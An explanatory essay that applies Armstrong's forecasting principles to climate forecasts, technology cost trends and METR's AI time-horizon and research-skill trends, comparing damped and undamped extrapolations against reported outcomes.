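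In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) presented a system of 99 rules for combining forecasts. They drew on the literature and on recorded sessions with five forecasting experts, including Armstrong, and adjusted the rules on 36 series. An analyst first describes a series by 18 features, such as its causal forces, an unstable recent trend or an unusual last observation. These features determine how the rules weight four methods: the no-change forecast, a regression line, and two kinds of exponential smoothing with a trend. The system produces a short-range and a long-range forecast and blends the two, giving the long-range one more weight as the horizon grows.

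In one example of the rules at work, Collopy and Armstrong examined General Motors' sales up to 1970 and suspected that something unusual had happened in the last year. They found that a strike had cost the company 20 percent of its annual sales. They adjusted the final value and marked it as unusual, which kept the system from treating the drop as the start of a decline.

On 90 annual series, the rules had a median error 13 percent lower than an equal average of the four methods one year ahead, and 42 percent lower six years ahead. They helped most when a series was stable, with a clear trend and little uncertainty, and the analysts knew the subject well. However, three of the four averaged methods project an undamped trend, so the average is a weak standard for forecasts six years ahead. In a 1999 comparison, Gardner found that a damped trend alone did about as well as the rules. Most of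 the 99 rules may therefore add little accuracy beyond what damping provides, though separate evidence supports the simple rule about contrary trends.

### The audit of climate forecasts

In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007) audited the chapter evaluating climate models in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. These models divide the planet into a grid and solve equations for the movement of air, water and heat. Armstrong's project had assembled 140 forecasting principles, and he and Green judged 127 of them relevant. They found enough information to rate 89 and concluded that the IPCC had violated 72. They described the IPCC's forecasts as the opinions of scientists "transformed by mathematics and obscured by complex writing".

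The two critics, who had helped develop the audit software, were the only raters. Each took about an hour to enter ratings after reading the chapter. They invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time they published. They said that strong empirical evidence supported only 31 of the 140 principles. Such an audit can reveal poor forecasting practice, but it does not measure a forecast's accuracy.

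Green and Armstrong's harshest principle was that unaided expert forecasts have no value when a situation is complex and uncertain. Their main recent evidence was Philip Tetlock's study of 284 commentators on politics and economics, who made more than 82,000 forecasts and did poorly against simple rules. Whether the principle applies to climate depends on whether a climate model is just an opinion in mathematical form. Green and Armstrong argued that models built only on the laws of physics would all give the same output. Modellers do have to estimate some processes, such as the behaviour of clouds, but their models can differ on how much warming more carbon dioxide will cause and still all project warming.

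In *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, posted on RealClimate, a site where climate scientists comment on their field, Gavin (2007) replied that the auditors had misunderstood how scientists build and test climate models. Modellers do not fit them to the history of global temperature, and have tested them on conditions outside the sample, such as the last ice age. They also forecast the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. These are real tests of the physics, but they do not provide the long record of forecasts and errors that a forecasting researcher would want.

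### A no-change forecast for the century

In *Validity of climate change forecasting for public policy decision making*, Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) tested a no-change forecast on annual global temperatures from Britain's Hadley Centre for 1850 to 2007. They used each year's temperature as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead, which produced 10,750 forecasts. The mean absolute error was 0.18°C at 20 years, 0.24°C at 50 and below 0.4°C at 100. They concluded that, with errors this small, even perfect forecasts would hardly help policymakers. They also forecast that every remaining year of the century would be within 0.5°C of the 2008 temperature.

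The largest error, 1.08°C, came from using the temperature in 1911, a cool year, as the forecast for 1998, a hot one. Small past errors are weak evidence that future errors will be small if the cause of warming is growing, and most of the forecasts covered periods when people emitted far less carbon dioxide than they do now.

They also compared no change with a warming rate of 0.03°C a year, which they took from the IPCC's 1992 projection. A ratio below 1 favours the IPCC rate.

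| Period and data | Forecasts | Error of IPCC rate divided by error of no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008, Hadley | 136 | 0.84 |
| 1992–2008, satellite | 136 | 0.95 |
| 1851–1975, Hadley | 7,550 | 7.67 |

The IPCC rate was more accurate in both comparisons over the period for which the IPCC had made it. Green and colleagues considered that period too short, so they applied the same rate from 1851 (the last row of the table), and it did very badly. They defended this by imagining a scientist in 1850 who notices the growth of industry and projects warming of 0.03°C a year. But the IPCC had derived that rate from emissions expected in the 21st century, and nobody had made such a forecast for the period from 1851. At 0.03°C a year, the world would have warmed by 3.75°C between 1850 and 1975, and no climate scientist thought that the emissions of those years could have caused that much warming.

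Their own forecast failed within 15 years. In NASA's surface temperature record, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were each 0.6 to 0.75°C warmer than 2008.

### What other forecasters found

Robert Fildes, the forecasting researcher who later criticised the Golden Rule, ran a better test with Kourentzes. *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change* (Fildes and Kourentzes, 2011) compared standard extrapolation methods, a neural network that also used carbon dioxide emissions, and DePreSys, a Hadley Centre climate model that starts each forecast from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. The figures are mean absolute errors in °C, and the dates are the years forecast.

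| Method | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.273 |
| Damped trend | 0.158 | 0.195 | 0.287 |
| Holt's straight-line trend | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.154 | 0.088 | 0.131 |
| DePreSys | – | 0.127 | – |

Over the longest period, the no-change forecast was slightly more accurate than the damped trend and clearly more accurate than the straight line. Once warming became steady, the straight line's error was less than half that of the no-change forecast. Damping, which had worked well on business data, added almost no accuracy here. For forecasts 20 years ahead, the network that used emissions had less than half the error of any of the other three methods. Fildes and Kourentzes took this as evidence that emissions are a cause of warming, and said their findings did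 not support those who reject global warming.

They also criticized climate models. DePreSys did worse than the straight line, and adding the straight-line forecast to it reduced its standard error by 18 percent, though they measured this on the same data they used to fit the combination. In forecasts ten years ahead for six individual places, the average of several other climate models had 2.7 times the error of a no-change forecast. They concluded that it was misguided to focus mainly on controlling carbon dioxide on the basis of such models. That is hard to reconcile with their own 20-year results, in which emissions were so useful for forecasting.

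The climate scientist Noel Keenlyside welcomed the exercise but doubted that the rankings were reliable. In *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, Keenlyside (2011) pointed out that the results depend heavily on the period and rest on few independent events. The 16 forecasts that include DePreSys span only 25 years, or two and a half separate decades. The models that did badly on individual places were also not designed to predict local changes over ten years. Natural swings in the oceans matter a great deal over a decade, but greenhouse gases dominate over a century. A model can therefore forecast the next ten years in one town badly and still be useful for projecting the global average in 2100.

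Fildes and Kourentzes also published forecasts for the years after 2007. Their damped trend gave a rise of 0.22°C from 2007 to 2017, and their straight line gave 0.30°C. NASA's record shows a rise of about 0.26°C. For 2027, the damped trend gave a rise of 0.31°C and the straight line 0.52°C, but 2024 and 2025 were already about 0.6°C and 0.5°C warmer than 2007. So far the straight line has been closer at the longer horizon.

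### The bet with Al Gore

In 2007 Armstrong challenged Al Gore, the former US vice president, to a $20,000 bet. Gore would choose a climate model and Armstrong would forecast no change. HuffPost's *Betting on Climate* quotes the original terms: forecasts of annual temperature at individual weather stations, one to ten years ahead, scored by average absolute error. Gore declined. Armstrong then kept score of an imaginary bet, with warming of 3°C per century as Gore's side, and judged each month by satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere.

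After five years, Armstrong reported in *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* that the no-change forecast had been closer in 40 of 60 months. According to Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, it was also closer in more months over the full decade from 2008 to 2017, although high warming in the last two years favoured the other side.

Much of this lead came from the way Armstrong set up the contest. He assigned Gore a forecast of 0.3°C per decade, but the IPCC's 2007 report projected about 0.2°C per decade at the surface, as the climate blog Moyhu (2018) pointed out. A writer at the economics site Econlib noticed that Armstrong would win even if 49 percent of the predicted warming occurred. A rise of 0.14°C in a decade, for example, would be closer to no change than to the 0.3°C assigned to Gore, but closer to the IPCC's 0.2°C than to no change. Armstrong told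 Econlib (2007) that the bet was about the size of the errors and not the direction of change. That is a fair way to compare forecasts, but winning such a bet is not evidence that warming has stopped.

Counting the months in which each forecast was closer made the result even less informative. After one year the two forecasts differed by only 0.03°C, so which was closer depended on the weather, yet those early months counted as much as later ones. According to *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021), the satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3°C per decade from 2007 to 2020, but Armstrong's no-change forecast had still been closer in slightly more months. He was already behind on an equivalent score based on annual values. Armstrong had put his chance of winning at somewhat under 70 percent because of natural variation, and had said that policy would need tests over hundreds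 of years.

### Was the no-change forecast conservative?

A no-change forecast was conservative by Armstrong's early definition, since it predicted the least possible change. Under the definition he adopted in 2015, a conservative forecast must agree with what is known about the situation. Green and Armstrong used this idea against climate scientists in *Forecasting global climate change* (2014), arguing that the procedures behind forecasts of dangerous warming went beyond established knowledge.

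Their argument depends on their view that little was known about the causes. In 2007 they had called the evidence on key relationships weak or absent, and asked whether carbon dioxide raises temperature or temperature raises carbon dioxide. Both happen, and the second effect does not rule out the first. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat that the Earth would otherwise lose to space, and its concentration was rising. Fildes and Kourentzes note that by 2007 few scientists in the field doubted that the Earth was warming and that human activity was partly responsible.

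The omission is harder to defend in light of the gasoline forecast, in which Armstrong set aside three years of rising prices because of a theory about cartels. With temperature, the known cause and the recent trend pointed the same way, so the series was not contrary and his rule for dropping a trend did not apply. Uncertainty about the models justified reducing the forecast rate of warming, as a damped trend does, but not setting it at zero for the rest of the century. The zero-warming forecast does not meet the definition he later adopted.

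## Moore's law and AI progress: extrapolating technology trends

In his 2001 chapter, Armstrong warned that multiplicative trends can be risky in long-range forecasts and may need damping. He illustrated the danger with Mark Twain's joke that the lower Mississippi, which had lost 242 miles of its length in 176 years, would be less than two miles long in another 742 years. In 2015, however, Armstrong and colleagues supported extrapolating Moore's law, one of the fastest multiplicative trends on record. They stated it as a doubling of computer performance roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century and they expected its causes to persist, so they thought it would not be conservative to forecast a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed.

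A forecaster can follow both pieces of advice by damping every multiplicative trend except those that are long, steady and have lasting causes. Deciding which trends qualify is hard, and when growth is fast, the decision greatly affects the forecast. The table shows forecasts for a quantity that has doubled every year and now stands at 1. In the damped rows, φ reduces the yearly growth of the quantity's logarithm.

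| Forecast | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling continues | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | none |
| Damped, φ = 0.9 | 1.9 | 13 | 58 | 512 |
| Damped, φ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Last year's amount added every year | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6 | none |

Five years ahead, the undamped forecast is five times the forecast damped with φ = 0.8. For a quantity that grows by 10 percent a year, the two forecasts would be 1.61 and 1.29 times the starting value, so the undamped one would be only 25 percent higher.

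Evidence soon emerged that the trend in the Moore's law example had slowed. In July 2015, three months after the paper appeared online, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's last two generations of chips had taken closer to two and a half years than two. At that pace, ten years would bring a 16-fold increase instead of a 32-fold one, and the undamped forecast would be too high by a factor of two. Damping the two-year doublings with φ at 0.8 would have produced a forecast of a 6.5-fold increase, which is too low by a factor of 2.5. Heavy damping can therefore be less accurate than no damping even when a trend slows noticeably.

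### Acceleration and over-forecasting

Armstrong was firmer about extrapolating acceleration, which had harmed accuracy more often than it helped in the studies he reviewed. He thought it might be reasonable in a short-term forecast with good data and a good causal explanation, such as early in the life of a new product, but doubted that analysts would recognise such a case. Steven Schnaars tested this directly in 1984 by applying six extrapolation methods to 98 annual series of product sales, making almost 1,500 forecasts one to five years ahead. According to Armstrong, the simplest methods did well, and those that included the square of time were especially inaccurate.

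In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, Schnaars reviewed 30 years of published forecasts about new technologies, products and markets. According to Gardner, Schnaars found that business forecasters had mostly predicted too much growth, and that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that MIT's *Technology Review* had done poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies.

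These warnings may not apply to a steady exponential. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a larger amount each year, but its logarithm rises in a straight line and accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. Also, Schnaars studied business forecasts, which depend on whether people will buy a product as well as on how cheap or capable it becomes. A technology can improve as predicted and still sell less than forecast.

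### Tests on about 60 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. At successive dates in each record, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. Much as Armstrong would have expected, a formula that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the final comparison.

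The two laws perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and cost halves every six. Cost then falls 29 percent with each doubling of production, and forecasts based on time match those based on production. If production stopped growing, Wright's law would predict much slower progress than Moore's law.

Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew steadily with the horizon, typically by 2.5 percent a year. For example, from data ending in 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11.

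Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, improved on this method by starting each forecast from the latest cost instead of from a fitted trend line. They treated the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. To forecast $h$ years ahead, they extended the average of the last $m$ yearly changes:

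$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t + h\,\frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

If the shocks are independent and have standard deviation $K$, the expected squared error is

$$K^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it becomes the larger of the two once the horizon $h$ exceeds the length of the historical record $m$. This provides some of the missing support for Armstrong's guideline on horizons longer than the record. It is a reason to shrink the trend estimate, though towards the rate of similar technologies, which need not be zero.

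Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because a good year for a technology tends to follow a good year. Using more history, up to 16 years, made the forecasts more accurate, which fits Armstrong's advice to use all relevant data for long horizons.

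They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The next table shows the factor by which a forecast would miss if its error were one standard deviation. It combines their fitted relation between speed of improvement and volatility with the error formula for five years of history, without allowing for the correlation between years.

| Technology | 1 year ahead | 5 years | 10 years |
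|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls about 7 percent a year | 1.08 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Cost halves every year | 1.8 | 5.6 | 20 |

For the fast technology, a typical five-year forecast error is as large as the gap between a forecast of continued doubling and a damped-trend forecast with φ = 0.8. A single outcome would therefore be weak evidence of which forecaster had the better method.

If technology trends usually faded, undamped forecasts would predict too much progress. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in such forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. This is evidence against routinely damping forecasts over a decade, and mild evidence for damping them over two decades.

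Their choice of technologies probably makes the undamped trend look more accurate than it is. They began with 66 and dropped the 13 whose improvement over the full record was not statistically significant, including gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster partway through one of those records could not have known to exclude it. The sample also has few fast-improving technologies. Costs fell by more than 12 percent a year for only five of the remaining 53, namely transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Many of the others are chemicals whose data stop around 1972.

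Lafond also worked on a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which found that forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws nearly always err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Knowing how much of a product the world has made therefore adds little to a forecast based on the date alone. Researchers who use these laws do not always expect a trend to continue forever. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) describes the laws as the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting technology costs, but it forecasts a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour for wind.

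Trend projections have also beaten experts, at least on energy. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a comparison of the two on six technologies, including nuclear power, wind and solar modules. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the projections from experience curves were more accurate than the experts' estimates. Experts have erred towards pessimism as well as the optimism that Schnaars' findings might suggest. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic, whereas Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear costs that were too low by a factor of about three for decades.

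### AI time horizons

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert, mostly by timing people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the human working time required for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended.

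METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series, which starts with models from 2019. For models since 2023, the estimate is 165 days on METR's original tasks and 131 days on an enlarged set, so changing the test shortened it by 34 days.

Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) includes a forecast, made on 14 January 2026, of the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year, which we can now compare with the outcome. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The author, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, then allowed for a possible speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40.

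In November 2026 METR released new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), crediting The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months. The table compares that outcome with simple one-year projections from a starting point of five hours.

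| Forecast | Hours |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 |
| Doubling every 196 days, damped with φ = 0.8 | 14 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 18 |
| Doubling every 165 days | 23 |
| The author's median | 24 |
| Doubling every 131 days | 35 |
| Reported outcome, taking a working week as 40 hours | 40 |

Damping made the forecast worse, and the fastest trend came closest, which is the opposite of what Armstrong's warning about multiplicative trends would suggest. The expert's adjustment beat the long-run trend but did no better than projecting the growth since 2023. This comparison covers one year of one series, the new results come from a different set of tasks, and METR published the 131-day estimate two weeks after the author's forecast.

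Forecasts of further acceleration have done less well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, included a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A commenter pointed out that the accelerating curve required four hours at 80 percent by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours at 50 percent. If its two horizons stood in the same ratio as GPT-5's, its horizon at 80 percent would be about 55 minutes, less than a quarter of what the curve required.

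The January forecast may have been an overcorrection too. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The forecast's author then raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours, well above the working week reported in November.

But growth did speed up, and METR had noticed early signs of it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) notes that METR's first report suggested a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, based on only six data points. A cautious forecaster would have discounted such a short record and been wrong. The same post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, took up a sizable share of spending on computing. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

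Armstrong wrote in 2001 that multiplicative trends need data with small measurement errors, and METR's series is weak in this respect. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the horizon could have been barely longer than its predecessor's or 13 times as long. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using.

The series also gives little evidence about work that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extending the time-horizon trend to all research work would mean assuming that progress on checkable tasks carries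 over to the rest.

### A ten-month trend in research skill

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure one kind of judgment, skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. They gave 20 AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model decided what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model had a multiplier of 2.

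The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The fast trend covers less than a year, and the 95 percent interval for its doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months. If the trend continued for another year, the multiplier would grow 16-fold at the 3.0-month estimate, with a range from 5-fold to more than 130-fold across the interval.

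The speed-up also depends on what one measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored models by the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing the models used, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months. One possible reason is that scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a model with slightly better ideas can match the expert's final score many hours sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn put the fast trend into an existing forecasting model to illustrate what would follow if it continued. The model's probability of a runaway in AI progress driven by research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Both results depend on extending a ten-month trend for several times its length.

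### Armstrong's rules applied to AI

Armstrong died in 2023, before METR published its first time horizons, so what follows is an application of his rules and not a view he held. (Stuart Armstrong, who has studied predictions about AI, is a different person.)

The guideline on short records applies most strongly to *TasteVal*. For any forecast more than about ten months ahead, it calls for damping the trend and averaging it with trends from similar series. For example, averaging the growth rate since December 2025 with METR's long-run rate gives roughly 8-fold growth over the next year instead of 16-fold. The final scores in *TasteVal* would lower the forecast further.

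METR's data cover a longer period, but the fast pace goes back only to about 2024. The recent trend has so far given better forecasts one year ahead. Three years ahead, the forecast depends mostly on which trend is used. Starting from tasks of 40 hours, a doubling every 3.6 months leads to tasks that would take a person about 20 working years, while a doubling every 196 days leads to tasks of about one working year. Armstrong's rules favour moving a three-year forecast towards the slower rate, because the fast trend would have to continue for longer than anyone has observed it.

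They also advise against forecasting that the doubling time will keep shrinking. There are causal arguments for forecasting it anyway. Planned Obsolescence argues that very long projects can be split into shorter ones, so agents that reliably complete tasks of about two weeks might make progress on projects of any size. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI may have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Armstrong required causal explanations like these for an exception, but he also required good data, and METR's measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks.

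The same causes are a reason not to damp the trend heavily. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that damping is not conservative when forecasters expect a change in causes to strengthen a trend, and AI that speeds up AI research would be such a change. A limit on spending would weaken the trend. Moore's law had grown steadily for half a century when Armstrong and colleagues made it an exception, but the AI series covers only seven years and has already changed pace once. A forecaster who wants to treat it as another Moore's law needs evidence from outside the series about future spending and research.
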